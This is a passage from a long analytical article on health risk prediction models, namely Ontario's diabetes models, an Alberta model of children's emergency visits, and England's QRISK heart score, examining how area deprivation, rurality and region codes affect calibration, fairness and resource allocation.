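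| Next 5% | 59.4 | 26.5% | 3.85 | 3.45 |
| Next 15% | 58.3 | 16.5% | 3.44 | 3.15 |
| Bottom 79% | 31.8 | 11.4% | 3.38 | 2.87 |
| Developed diabetes | 53.7 | 19.5% | 3.54 | 3.15 |

Age separates the bottom 79% from everyone else, but the top three groups have nearly the same average age. Those three differ mainly in their share of immigrants, the kind of neighbourhood they live in, and their share of women, which rises from about 42% to 60% in the top 1%. Diabetes rates differ less between neighbourhoods than the table might suggest. In the 2016 test data, 0.24% of examples from the most deprived fifth of areas ended in diabetes, against 0.16% from the least deprived fifth. For ethnic concentration, the rates were 0.26% in the highest fifth and 0.22% in the lowest, with lower rates in between.

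Immigrants also make up twice as large a share of the top 1% as of the people who developed diabetes. A model that ranks people correctly can still produce this difference, since most cases occur among the many people at moderate risk.

In the complications study, the top 1% for every complication had a significantly lower share of immigrants than the full cohort (about 19%) and a lower ethnic concentration score. Ravaut and colleagues cite earlier research finding that immigrants with diabetes are less likely to have these complications.

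Both results can be right because the models cover different people. The onset model covers people without diabetes, so anything that makes the disease more common in a group raises that group's scores. The complications model covers people who already have diabetes, so its inputs can reflect only differences in how the disease progresses. An immigrant who was healthy on arrival and developed diabetes recently may have a lower risk of complications than a long-term resident who has had it for twenty years.

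The label may also contribute, because the complications model predicts visits to hospitals and ambulatory clinics, and Ravaut and colleagues could not count problems that family doctors treated. If some immigrants go to hospital less often for the same illness, because of language, working hours or distance, the model will score them as healthier than they are. The study cannot separate this effect from a real difference in risk.

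### What the two rankings would do to funding

In this invented example, two districts have 10,000 adults each, and district A has many more immigrants.

| | District A | District B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with diabetes | 1,200 | 800 |
| New cases a year | 105 | 75 |
| Hospital visits for complications per 100 people with diabetes | 5 | 8 |
| Total visits for complications | 60 | 64 |

If the province divides prevention money by expected new cases, district A gets 58% of it. If it divides complications money by expected visits, A gets 48%. If it pays only for the patients with the highest complication scores, most of the money may go to B, because A's many patients each have a lower risk. If one in six serious complications in A never leads to a hospital visit, the true total is 72, and A should have received 53% of the complications money.

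An error like this could also reinforce itself. Less money for district A means fewer clinics, which could mean fewer recorded visits in the data for the next version of the model. Rosella and Harish (2022) warn in *Machine Learning Applied to Routinely Collected Health Administrative Data* that a model that underestimates risk could widen existing gaps in care when it is used to allocate resources.

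Ravaut and colleagues estimate that the five complications cost $3.9 billion a year in Ontario, and the 1% of patients with the highest scores account for about $440 million of it. They suggest targeting the communities with the highest predicted risk with measures such as subsidised fruit and vegetables or payments to doctors for closer follow-up. The cost figures show where hospital spending is concentrated, but not how much of it these measures would prevent, which could differ between districts.

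### What the calibration checks covered

For the onset model, Ravaut and colleagues compared predicted and observed risk by sex, age, immigration status, deprivation, ethnic concentration and number of contacts with the health system. They judged the match good in every group except people with many contacts, whose risk the model slightly overestimated. For the complications model, they describe subgroups by age, sex, immigration, deprivation and ethnic concentration. Neither set of subgroups includes rurality or region.

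Harish and colleagues later wrote that the four Ontario models were well calibrated in groups that included rural residents, but they gave no figures and did not specify which models they had checked. The avoidable-admissions study came closest to a regional check. Its maps of predicted and actual admissions across Ontario's 74 health subregions showed similar patterns, with high risk in the rural north-west. That is reassuring about one related model, but the diabetes models have different labels and inputs.

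A regional check would have been hard for the diabetes onset model and easy for the complications model. A region with 1% of the province's people would contribute about 20 of the 1,967 new diabetes cases in the onset test data, and chance alone could put that number anywhere from 11 to 29. The same region would contribute about 113 of the 11,254 cardiovascular outcomes in the complications test data, with chance variation from roughly 92 to 134. That is precise enough to reveal whether the model underestimated the region's risk by a third.

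The published checks also have limits for the groups they did cover. The onset study's chart plots observed rates and average predictions on separate vertical axes, so a reader can see that they rise and fall together but can't easily spot a constant gap between them. The article gives no observed-to-expected ratios. The overall calibration curve shows that the model overestimated risk for the 5% of examples with the highest scores. People from neighbourhoods with high ethnic concentration are over-represented in that group, but an average over a fifth of neighbourhoods does not show whether the overestimate affects them more.

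The deprivation fifths also leave some people out. The onset test data contain 927,230 examples, but the five groups add up to 915,223, so 12,007 examples (1.3%) have no deprivation score. In the complications test data, 5,480 of the 265,406 patients (2.1%) have none. Ravaut and colleagues do not describe these people. They probably include First Nations people on reserves, which the Ontario index omits, and people whose address did not match a census area. The models still make predictions for them, because the trees learn which branch to use for missing values at each split. Comparing the fifths cannot show whether those predictions are right, and only 27 of the unscored onset examples ended in diabetes, too few for a separate check.

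### Neighbourhood scores from 2004 to 2008

Ravaut and colleagues date the marginalisation scores in both studies to 2004–2008, but the test outcomes occurred in 2016, when the scores were at least seven years old. The scores were at least two years old when the onset model made its forecasts and at least four years old when the complications model did. Some other area inputs may be newer, because they call their census data "recent" in the onset article and list the 2001, 2006 and 2011 censuses in the complications article.

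Old scores cause errors when a person has moved since 2008 or when their neighbourhood has changed. A suburb that many immigrants have joined since 2008 would still have a low score for ethnic concentration, and the onset model could underestimate risk there. In a poor district that has since become expensive, the model could overestimate the new residents' risk.

The AUCs already reflect these errors, because the test patients had old scores too, but the subgroup checks may miss them. Suppose a model predicts 100 diabetes cases in the areas that the old index puts in the most deprived fifth. It predicts 70 of them in districts that are still poor, where 84 occur, and 30 in districts that have since become well off, where 16 occur. Overall, 100 cases are predicted and 100 occur, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1 even though the model underestimates risk in the districts that are still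 poor.

Updating the scores without retraining could also make the predictions less accurate, because the model learned how much a score from 2004–2008 matters for an outcome years later, and a more recent score might need more weight. A health system that wants to use either model should retrain it with the area data that will be available at the time of prediction, then compare the predictions for people whose neighbourhood changed group.

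### What a coordinate can encode and reveal

Latitude has no direct effect on diabetes or on the severity of COVID-19 that would explain its place in these models, so it must be a proxy for something else, and in Ontario it could be a proxy for several things at once. Most of the population lives in the far south. North of about 51°, most residents live in First Nations communities, many of which have no year-round road. A decision tree that splits at 51° is therefore in effect splitting patients by Indigenous identity, even if the data has no variable for it.

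Distance to specialists is another candidate, but latitude measures it badly. Ottawa, which has teaching hospitals, is at almost the same latitude as Barry's Bay, a village about two hours' drive to the west. A model with both coordinates can separate them after enough splits, but the COVID-19 model has only latitude. If access to specialists is what matters, travel time to the nearest one would be a better input, and a planner could understand and question it. Coordinates do have one advantage over health regions, since they stay the same when a province redraws its boundaries.

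Precise location also makes it easier to identify people. A dissemination area of 500 residents, spread evenly over 80 years of age, has about three people of each sex for each birth year. Adding country of birth will often narrow the group to one person. The onset model uses all of these details, and a pair of coordinates can be more specific than a dissemination area. If a report on a single prediction lists a patient's coordinates, birth year, sex and recent hospital visits, a neighbour could probably name the patient.

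The Ontario researchers reduced the risk of re-identifying patients by working on a secure platform at ICES, the non-profit institute that holds the coded records and restricts access to them. The risk returns when outputs such as a table of explanations for individual patients or a map of high-risk cases leave that platform. Rounding coordinates gives less protection in sparsely populated areas. One decimal place of latitude is about 11 km, which covers a large share of Toronto but may contain only one small community in the north. Merging neighbouring areas until each holds a minimum number of people is safer, but it also blurs the local differences that the coordinates were meant to capture.

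### The limit to planning, and what came later

Ravaut and colleagues make a reasonable case for including social data. Clinical models usually leave such data out, but in the complications study, features of a patient's area, such as income and ethnic concentration, were consistently among the 20 most predictive inputs. They argue that a model with this information could help a health system direct prevention to the communities that need it most and so reduce health disparities. Leaving out social data could cause a model to underestimate the risk in poor neighbourhoods.

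They also state in both articles that they did not build the models for individual patient care. This limit suits area data, because a neighbourhood's average is relevant to deciding where to open a screening clinic. A doctor who uses that average to decide which patient to call risks the ecological fallacy.

The complications article does not keep strictly to this limit. It suggests that a model that overestimates risk would still be suitable for targeting resources and for finding individuals who would benefit from closer follow-up, which is a decision about patients. Rosella and Harish, who both worked on the two models, took the stricter view a year later that overestimates can waste resources and leave real need unmet. Their later view is more convincing when the budget is fixed, because giving a place to someone whose risk the model overstates means someone else does not get one.

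In both articles, the researchers call for external and prospective validation before anyone deploys the models. Rosella and Harish add that developers must decide whether they want a research product or a working tool, since a tool needs monitoring as the data change. Their example is the COVID-19 model, which the team built before new variants spread in Ontario. Gutierrez and colleagues reported in December 2021 that Ontario was not using models of this kind to support its COVID-19 decisions.

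As of late 2026, no one appears to have externally validated either diabetes model or reported its use in funding or care. In related work, Rosella, Hurst and colleagues (2024) set out plans for a separate tool to predict avoidable admissions in *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population-based avoidable hospitalization*. That work would not test the diabetes models.

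## Rurality and health zones in an Alberta model of children's hospital use

In an Alberta model, rurality ranked above every measure of illness as a predictor of how often children with medical complexity went to an emergency department (Sidra, Pietrosanu and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical and socioeconomic predictors of hospital use and emergency department visits*). Ontario also has a single public health system, but in the most accurate of its diabetes models, inputs taken from a person's address mostly ranked behind laboratory results. Children with medical complexity have at least one complex chronic condition and need substantial care or medical technology in daily life. They are about 1% of children, but in 2015–16 they accounted for 57% of Canadian hospital costs for children and youth.

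The researchers used provincial records on 12,621 such children who first left hospital with one of these diagnoses between 2010 and 2013. More than half were under a year old. The model predicted days in hospital and emergency visits over the next year and the next five years. The researchers built it to find out which inputs predict hospital use, and they did not propose it as a tool for clinics.

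The clinical inputs included the length of the first hospital stay, the number of long-term medicines and the type and number of conditions. The child's postcode determined a rurality category, two deprivation scores, six census measures and which of five zones the child lived in. Alberta Health Services, the provincial health authority, ran care through these zones. Another input recorded whether the mother had used mental health services in the year before the child's first admission.

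### Any visit, then how many

Many of the children had no emergency visits in the first year, and a few had a great many. Sidra and colleagues therefore used a two-part design called a hurdle model. One part predicts whether a child has any visits, and the other predicts how many, using only the children who had at least one:

expected visits = chance of at least one visit × average visits among children who had any

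The first-year estimates for a child in a remote rural area were 0.67 and 2.62, which multiply to about 1.76 visits. For a child in a metropolitan area, they were 0.55 and 2.00, or 1.10 visits. These visit figures are probably lower than ordinary averages because the second part of the model predicts the logarithm of the count, to limit the influence of extreme cases. The ratio between the two areas, about 1.6, is more informative than the visit figures themselves.

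The model was not very accurate. In the 10% of children held out for testing, the AUC was about 0.71 for having any hospital stay and 0.61 for having any emergency visit. The second part of the model explained 19% of the variation in the number of emergency visits in the first year and 10% over five years. Sidra and colleagues suggest that the records may contain too little information. The model may still describe averages over thousands of children, but it predicts poorly for any one child.

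### Illness predicted hospital days and place predicted emergency visits

The best predictors of hospital days were the length of the first stay and whether the child had one complex condition or several. Among children who returned to hospital in the first year, the length of the first stay was at least nine times as important as any other input in predicting the number of days.

Emergency visits followed a different pattern. In the first year, rurality was nearly as important as the length of the first stay in predicting whether a child would have an emergency visit. Among children who did, the top predictors of the number of visits were rurality, health zone and the mother's use of mental health services. Over five years, rurality was at least four times as important as any other input.

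These importance scores need careful interpretation. The area's employment rate was the top predictor of having any emergency visit within five years, yet varying it barely changed the average prediction. Sidra and colleagues think it matters only in combination with other inputs. Overfitting is another possible explanation. The AUC of that part of the model fell from 0.78 in training to 0.62 in testing, and trees can easily fit chance patterns in census percentages, which take many values.

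The result for rurality has more support. A companion study of the same children, *Clinical and Socioeconomic Associations With Hospital Days and Emergency Department Visits* (2024), used a regression model and found that rural children had 1.73 times as many emergency visits as urban children. It also linked deprivation to more visits, but the tree model did not show this link on average. Both studies used the same records, so a flaw in those records could have affected the rurality result in both.

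One such flaw is missing data. Sidra and colleagues excluded 1,515 children because they lacked socioeconomic data, and about two-thirds of these had no rurality category. Where census figures existed, the excluded children came from areas with lower incomes and fewer high-school graduates. A health system using the model would have to score these children too, and the study provides no evidence of how well the model would perform for them.

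### Estimated visits by zone and rurality

The table shows the model's estimates of the average number of emergency visits among children who had at least one. The first number in each cell covers one year and the second covers five. A dash means that the zone has no such areas or that fewer than 50 children in the study lived in them.

| Zone | Metropolitan | Urban | Rural | Remote rural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
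| Calgary | 1.87 / 3.80 | – | 2.37 / 5.74 | – |
| Central | 2.03 / 3.85 | – | 2.57 / 5.83 | – |
| Edmonton | 1.96 / 3.86 | – | – | – |
| North | – | 2.33 / 4.70 | 3.05 / 7.27 | 3.11 / 7.40 |
| South | – | 1.96 / 3.95 | 2.53 / 6.00 | – |

In each zone where a comparison is possible, rural children had 27–31% more visits in the first year than children in the zone's towns or cities, and 51–55% more over five years. The zone made less difference, except in the North, where rural children had about a fifth more first-year visits than rural children elsewhere. Remote children in the North visited barely more often than rural children there, although they presumably have fewer clinics nearby.

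### What an emergency visit means in different places

Rural children may have a high number of visits because they are sicker or because their access to care differs, and Sidra and colleagues lean towards access. Alberta's two large children's hospitals are in Edmonton and Calgary. In rural Alberta, family doctors also staff the local emergency department, which may leave them fewer hours for their clinics. A city child with an ear infection might see a family doctor in a clinic, while a rural child with the same infection sees one in the emergency department, and only the rural child's visit is counted. The dataset had no information on primary care availability, so the model could not separate the two explanations.

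Parents' decisions also affect the visit count. Lysak (2024), in *Children with medical complexity in the emergency department*, reports that parents of these children often make a calculated decision to visit, as "the last resort" after they have tried everything else. If so, a visit can reflect the lack of alternatives as much as the severity of the illness.

Distance can have the opposite effect. Xi, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Value of an automated machine learning model with post-hoc explanation*, surveyed 1,879 residents of Tibetan regions of China and found that 42% had sought care more than 14 days after symptoms began. Distance to the county hospital was the third most important predictor of delay, after age and the hospital's quality rating. The survey took place in hospitals, so it missed people who never went to one. These regions are very different from Alberta, but a long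 drive could deter families in both places.

In this invented example, three places each have 100 equally ill children. Each child has two episodes a year that need same-day care, so each place has 200 episodes a year.

| Place | Seen in a clinic | Seen in an emergency department | Not seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City with evening clinics | 140 | 60 | 0 |
| Town whose clinic doctors also staff the emergency department | 60 | 140 | 0 |
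| Settlement two hours from a hospital | 40 | 50 | 110 |

A model that predicts emergency visits perfectly would forecast 60 for the city, 140 for the town and 50 for the settlement. If the province divides $250,000 for care coordinators in proportion to these forecasts, they get $60,000, $140,000 and $50,000 respectively. Poor access makes the town look high-need, while even worse access makes the settlement look low-need. Calibration checks would not reveal this problem, because the predicted visits match the recorded ones. The error is treating emergency visits as a measure of need. Spending, the label used for Medicare's risk score, has the same weakness.

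A coarse rurality code adds a second error. If the town and the settlement are both coded as "rural" and no other feature distinguishes them, the model predicts 95 visits for each. The observed-to-expected ratio is then 1.47 in the town and 0.53 in the settlement, but exactly 1 for rural children overall.

A place can also lose funding when access improves. Suppose the town opens its clinic in the evenings and 80 visits move there from the emergency department. After retraining, the model predicts 60 visits, and the town's share of the budget falls from 56% to 35%, although its children are as ill as before.

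Hospital days are probably a better measure of illness, but distance can affect them too. A doctor may keep a child from a distant village in hospital for an extra night because the family could not get back quickly if the child got worse.

### Health regions that change or disappear

Health zone was among the top predictors of the number of first-year emergency visits, but it is an administrative category that a government can abolish. Ontario has already replaced the 14 Local Health Integration Networks that the 2019 diabetes model used as an input. In November 2019 the province grouped them into five interim regions without changing their boundaries (Ontario Ministry of Health, *Connected Care Update*, 2019). On 1 April 2021 it moved their planning and funding work to a single agency, Ontario Health. The 14 bodies continued to provide home care under a new name (Ontario Ministry of Health,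 *Connected Care Update*, 2021).

Statistics Canada's *Health Regions* (2024) later replaced the 14 areas with six Ontario Health regions and reused six of the old codes. Code 3506 used to mean Mississauga Halton, in the suburbs west of Toronto, and now means North West. Marie's town, Kenora, was in the old North West network, code 3514, which no longer exists.

Suppose a logistic regression trained on the old codes adds 0.5 to the log-odds for code 3514, subtracts 0.3 for code 3506, and correctly estimates Marie's risk of hospital admission at 12%. If her record now carries the new code, 3506, the model applies the coefficient for the Toronto suburbs and lowers her estimated risk to 5.8%, below the 10% threshold for a weekly call from a nurse. The software reports no error, because 3506 is a valid code.

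An unfamiliar code leads to different problems, depending on how the developers set up the model:

- The software may reject the record. This is inconvenient, but someone will notice.
- A regression with a yes-or-no column for each region may set every column to "no". That is the same as placing the patient in the reference region, the one without a column. Marie's risk would be 7.6%, still too low for a call.
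- A tree model may treat the code as missing and score Marie like people with incomplete addresses.
- If the developers stored the code as a number, a split such as "above 4834" puts every larger code in the same group. Alberta's North Zone is 4835, so any new code above that would count as the North.

Changes in other provinces cause further kinds of failure. In 2023 Saskatchewan gave all seven of its regions new codes but kept their names, so a model would need only a table matching old codes to new ones. Statistics Canada notes that in 2024 Nova Scotia kept its names and codes but moved the boundaries. A check for unknown codes would miss this change, even though some patients had changed region without moving.

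### Alberta's five zones become seven corridors

Alberta's change is harder to fix because the new regions do not match the old ones. On 18 November 2024 the health minister announced that seven "corridors" would replace the five zones (Beeber, 2024, *New health corridors being launched*). The corridors are North-West, North-East, Edmonton, Central, Calgary, South-West and South-East, and their boundaries follow the routes people travel for care (Government of Alberta, *Regional health corridors*). The government planned to finish the change by summer 2026, and a July 2026 release described the corridors as already existing.

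Alberta Health Services also changed from a regional health authority to a provincial hospital corporation on 1 December 2025, according to its *Corporate Organization*. Other agencies now oversee primary care, continuing care, and mental health and addiction.

Matching the regions by name could misclassify some children, even though Edmonton, Calgary and Central appear on both lists. Lakeland Today reported, before the final map came out, that Cold Lake, Bonnyville, St. Paul and other communities would move from the North Zone to the Edmonton corridor. A rural child in Cold Lake would then enter the model as a rural child in the Edmonton Zone, a combination with fewer than 50 children in the study. The trees would still give a prediction, probably closer to the 2.4 to 2.6 first-year visits of rural children in other zones than to the 3.05 of the rural North, even though the child's illness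 and nearest hospital had not changed.

A program can avoid this problem for a while by continuing to assign the five old zones by postcode. Some programs may do so by accident, because the newest Statistics Canada boundary file, as of April 2026, described September 2024, when Alberta still had its zones. The codes would then be consistent, but the model learned from visits between 2010 and 2018, and the link between zone and emergency visits may have weakened as the system changed. In an interview for *Nobody Was Saying ‘Blow It All Up’* (Frangou, 2026), Paul Parks, an emergency doctor in Medicine Hat, called the system more chaotic and disorganised than ever.

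A better fix is to assign each past patient to a corridor by postcode, retrain the model, and compare predicted with observed visits in each corridor using the most recent data. The rurality categories need the same attention, because Alberta Health Services defined them and its role has changed.

### When rurality is worth keeping

Rurality is still useful for planning services where children live. Rural and remote children made up 24% of those in the analysis but, by a rough calculation from the published estimates, about 33% of expected first-year emergency visits. A forecast that gave every child the provincial average would predict about 3,290 visits from them, while the model's estimates imply about 4,550, or 1.38 times as many. Other inputs would close some of this gap, since census measures also differ between town and country. Sidra and colleagues did not report how the model performs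 without rurality, so the exact loss is unknown.

A rural hospital that expects more emergency visits from children on ventilators needs trained nurses and the right equipment, whether the children come because they are sicker or because the clinic is closed. But the forecast has to be accurate for that hospital, which requires current codes and a calibration check for each combination of rurality and region.

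The reason matters much more when a health system uses the same forecast to decide which children get a care coordinator, or whether a town needs longer clinic hours. Planners would then need data on clinic hours and travel times as well as a rurality code. They would also need to measure the care that children went without, for example by surveying families, because few visits could reflect either good clinics or a long drive.

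Alberta may soon have organisations that could use such forecasts. The Government of Alberta's *Alberta strengthens local primary care* (2026) announced seven primary care corporations, one for each corridor. The government expects them to start work in spring 2027 and to help close gaps in rural care. Their regions may reflect access better than the old zones did, since they follow people's journeys to hospitals and clinics. But travel data leave out families who stayed at home because the hospital was too far away, so those families had no influence on the boundaries.

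## Area deprivation in QRISK, England's heart risk score

QRISK, the score that English GPs now use, estimates a person's chance of developing heart disease or having a stroke within ten years. It mainly guides decisions about statins, which lower cholesterol, and the University of Oxford estimates that the health service uses it to assess more than five million patients a year. British heart researchers deliberately included neighbourhood deprivation because they had found that the usual risk score underestimated the risk of people in poor areas relative to everyone else. The Ontario and Alberta researchers, by contrast, used place because it was in the records, and worked out afterwards what it might mean.

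### How the Framingham score misjudged poor areas

Until the late 2000s, British doctors relied on the Framingham score, which American researchers had built from a few thousand residents of one Massachusetts town. It uses age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, so it reflects poverty only through its effect on those factors.

Scottish researchers tested the score on 13,037 people who had joined health surveys in the 1980s and 1990s. They used each person's postcode to look up the Scottish Index of Multiple Deprivation, then compared predicted and observed coronary heart disease over ten years.

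| | Least deprived fifth | Most deprived fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men, predicted | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Men, observed | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Men, observed-to-expected ratio | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Women, predicted | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| Women, observed | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| Women, observed-to-expected ratio | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The score overestimated risk in every group, but much more in well-off areas. If doctors had prescribed strictly by the score, the most deprived fifth would have received about half as much treatment, relative to the disease they later developed, as the least deprived fifth.

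In an older group from Renfrew and Paisley, near Glasgow, the score was too low for everyone. Researchers tested it on 12,304 people who had joined a health study in the 1970s, when Scottish heart disease was near its peak. The score predicted 69% of cardiovascular deaths among people in non-manual occupations but only 52% among people in manual occupations, and it also did worse in deprived areas. The score was too low in this group and too high in the other, but in both it missed much of the difference in risk between rich and poor. Multiplying every prediction by the same number would correct the overall level but not that difference.

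Part of the explanation may be that risk factors are recorded crudely. A letter about the first QRISK described 3,350 people aged 50 to 75 in a Scottish aspirin trial. The share who currently smoked rose from 13% in the least deprived fifth of areas to 36% in the most deprived. Among the smokers, lifetime exposure rose from 30 to 34 pack-years (a pack-year is 20 cigarettes a day for a year). A yes-or-no question about smoking misses this difference in lifetime exposure, but the difference is too small to explain much of the gap in heart disease.

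### ASSIGN and the first QRISK

Scotland responded with ASSIGN. NHS Scotland's Right Decisions page *What is ASSIGN?* describes it as the first heart risk score anywhere to include social deprivation. Its developers used data on 13,297 people from the same surveys and added deprivation, family history and the number of cigarettes smoked a day.

Ranking accuracy barely improved. ASSIGN's AUC was 0.727 for men and 0.765 for women, compared with 0.716 and 0.741 for Framingham. When the researchers labelled the top 20% of scores as high risk, ASSIGN's group included 46.3% of the people who later had a cardiovascular event and Framingham's included 45.6%. About two-thirds of the people in the two groups were the same, but in the remaining third, ASSIGN's group included more people from deprived areas. Among people not labelled high risk using Framingham, the rate of events rose with deprivation.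 ASSIGN removed that gradient. The developers justified the score by its fairness rather than its accuracy, and cautioned that they had tested it only on the population they built it from.

England's version followed in 2007, when Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues published *Derivation and validation of QRISK, a new cardiovascular disease risk score*. They built the score from the general-practice records of 1.28 million people and tested it on those of 0.61 million more. The share of women QRISK labelled high risk was three times as large in the most deprived fifth of areas as in the least deprived fifth, and the share of men was 30% larger. The researchers found that the Framingham score overestimated risk by a factor of two in the most affluent fifth.

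The first version of QRISK wrongly gave cholesterol almost no effect on risk. About 70% of patients had no recorded ratio of total to HDL ("good") cholesterol, and the statistical method used to fill in the missing values caused the error. Critics suggested that this might have increased the importance of deprivation and body weight. The researchers improved the method, which gave cholesterol a plausible effect, and reported that the share of people at high risk in each deprivation group hardly changed. The error is therefore unlikely to have produced the deprivation result.

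Critics also questioned whether a fairer score was the right goal. According to Hippisley-Cox and colleagues, Macleod and others argued that Framingham's overestimates did little harm, because treating more people, including more poor men, would do more good than damage. Hippisley-Cox's team replied that the national treatment threshold fixes the extra resources available, so the issue is how to share them. This reply is convincing if appointments and drugs are scarce. It is weaker for a cheap drug, because a poor man whom Framingham put above the threshold could fall below it under QRISK and no longer be offered treatment.

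*Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2008) compared QRISK2, the next version, with a modified Framingham score at the 20% threshold then in use. QRISK2 moved 46,094 of Framingham's 112,156 high-risk patients below the threshold, and 16.6% of them developed cardiovascular disease within ten years. It moved 11,962 other patients above the threshold, and 23.3% of them developed it. These changes were accurate on average, but they shrank the high-risk group by about 30%.

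Later evidence from Scotland supports including deprivation. *Socioeconomic Deprivation* (Kimenai, Pirondini and colleagues, 2022) followed 15,506 people who had joined a family health study between 2006 and 2011. It compared ASSIGN with two scores that leave deprivation out, the European SCORE2 and the American Pooled Cohort Equations, after adjusting all three to the study's overall level of risk.

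| Score | Most deprived: observed / predicted | Ratio | Least deprived: observed / predicted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASSIGN | 9.13% / 8.39% | 1.09 | 6.21% / 6.45% | 0.96 |
| SCORE2 | 6.43% / 4.63% | 1.39 | 3.97% / 4.72% | 0.84 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 6.69% / 4.66% | 1.44 | 4.22% / 4.85% | 0.87 |

The observed figures differ between rows because each score counts a different set of illnesses. Without the adjustment, ASSIGN overestimated risk about twofold because its data came from a time when heart disease was far more common. A score that ranks neighbourhoods correctly can therefore still need regular updating.

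### What QRISK3 does with a postcode

The current version, QRISK3, dates from 2017. Its developers built it from the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84 at 981 English general practices and tested it on 2.67 million patients at another 328. They linked these records to hospital admissions and death registrations, which reduces the label bias that would arise if some practices recorded illness less fully than others.

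QRISK3 uses the patient's postcode to find the Townsend score of their census output area, which holds about 125 households. A higher score means more deprivation. The developers left out 45,295 people with no score, many of them homeless or living in newly built houses. Their study therefore gives no evidence on how well QRISK3 works for homeless people, whose risk is probably high.

QRISK3 includes ethnicity as a separate input with nine categories, so the postcode does not have to stand in for it. The American PREVENT equations leave race out. At the same age and with the same other risk factors, a Pakistani woman develops heart disease or stroke at 1.76 times the rate of a white woman, and a Black African woman at 0.68 times. But practices had recorded ethnicity for only 65% of women and 60% of men in the data, and QRISK3 treats "not recorded" as white. If a Pakistani woman's correct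 score is 10%, leaving her ethnicity blank lowers it to about 5.8%.

QRISK3 scored 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men on a measure similar to AUC. On average, it underpredicted ten-year risk. It predicted 4.7% for women and 6.4% for men, while the observed risks were 5.8% and 7.5%, although the developers reported close agreement within each tenth of predicted risk. They checked subgroups by age, ethnicity and existing illness, but not by deprivation or region. They also assigned practices to the training and test datasets at random, so the test does not show how QRISK3 would perform in a region missing from its training data.

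The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidance for England, sets the threshold at 10%. Its *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification* (2025) states that adults at or above this threshold should receive lifestyle advice and a high-intensity statin, or an alternative if they cannot take one. NICE's *Update information* states that it removed its reference to the online QRISK3 calculator in October 2025 because health professionals should not use the calculator for direct patient care. GPs can calculate the score in their own record software.

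A newer model, QR4, came out in 2024. Its developers used data on 16.9 million people and added nine risk factors. *New risk score for cardiovascular disease with improved performance*, a note from the NHS pharmacy service SPS, lists them, including chronic lung disease, learning disability and, for women, pre-eclampsia. The improvement in ranking is small. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.814 for men, against 0.812 for QRISK3 on the same patients. The gain may matter more for people with the added conditions. As of late 2026, QR4 does not appear to have replaced QRISK3 in English practice, and Patient.info's *QRISK3 cardiovascular risk calculator* (2026) still describes QRISK3 as widely used.

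### One patient, two postcodes

QRISK3 has one equation for women and another for men. Each adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk:

risk = 1 − S^exp(total)

Here S is the chance that a reference person stays free of heart disease and stroke for ten years. For women it is 0.98888.

Denise, an invented patient, is a white 43-year-old who smokes 15 cigarettes a day and takes tablets for high blood pressure. Her father had a heart attack at 52. The table shows how much each fact adds to her total, compared with the reference woman.

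| Input | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Age 43 | −0.03 |
| 15 cigarettes a day | 0.67 |
| Treated high blood pressure | 0.51 |
| Father's early heart disease | 0.45 |
| Systolic blood pressure of 145 | 0.29 |
| Cholesterol ratio of 4.5 | 0.16 |
| Body mass index of 30 | 0.08 |
| Total before the postcode | 2.13 |

The full equation also has terms that change some of these weights with age, but they are nearly zero at 43, the average age of the women in the data.

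QRISK subtracts the average Townsend score, 0.39, from the area's score and multiplies the result by 0.0772. If Denise lives in a comfortable area with a score of −4, her postcode contributes (−4 − 0.39) × 0.0772 = −0.34, which makes her total 1.79 and her risk about 6.5%. If she lives in a poor area with a score of 5, her postcode contributes 0.36, which makes her total 2.49 and her risk about 12.5%. Her GP should offer a statin in the second case, while in the first she is below the threshold.

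The nine-point difference between the areas doubles her hazard, the rate at which disease develops. The effect is much weaker for men because their weight for deprivation is less than half as large. For a man of about the same age, the same move multiplies the hazard by 1.35, so a risk of 6.5% would rise to only 8.7%, still below the threshold. Both areas are plausible, since each is about 1.4 standard deviations from the average.

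### Objections to scoring people by postcode

If Denise earns a good salary in the poor area, the score raises her estimated risk because of her neighbours' circumstances, which is an example of the ecological fallacy. Kimenai and Shah (2024), in *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores*, support including deprivation but think many people's circumstances differ from their area's. They add that researchers do not know which parts of deprivation matter most for heart disease, and that the scores need regular updates because areas become richer or poorer.

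The developers of the first QRISK replied that no individual measure of deprivation was both generally accepted and reliably recorded. This practical reason would no longer hold if practices reliably recorded income or education. Kimenai and colleagues cite an American study in which adding each person's own income and education to the Framingham score removed its bias against poorer people. Until English records contain such data, the choice is between an imprecise measure and none. The imprecise measure's errors also differ in their consequences, because a well-off woman in a poor area is offered treatment she can refuse, while a poor woman in a well-off area may not be offered it at all.

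Poor people in mixed or rural areas are the most likely to be in that second position. The Townsend score can also understate rural poverty, because it counts households without a car as deprived, and a poor family in a village with no bus may have to keep a car. Suppose a village and a city district are equally poor, but 15% of village households and 35% of city households have no car. If the standard deviation of that share is 10 percentage points, the village's Townsend score is two points lower. That lowers a woman's estimated hazard by about 14%, which would reduce a risk of 11% to 9.5%.

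A doctor who notices this can correct for it. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that draft NICE guidance let doctors consider a statin for a patient who scores below 10% if the patient wants one or the score may underestimate the risk. But this relies on the doctor knowing the patient, so people who rarely see a doctor are the least likely to benefit. Practices that search their records for high-risk patients would miss the woman in the village.

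A third objection is that a higher score does not ensure that a patient receives treatment. NICE's *Will CVD prevention widen health inequalities?*, an older expert paper, reports substantial socioeconomic gradients in statin use in the UK. It also gives examples from preventive prescribing of the "inverse care law", the tendency for people who need care most to get the least.

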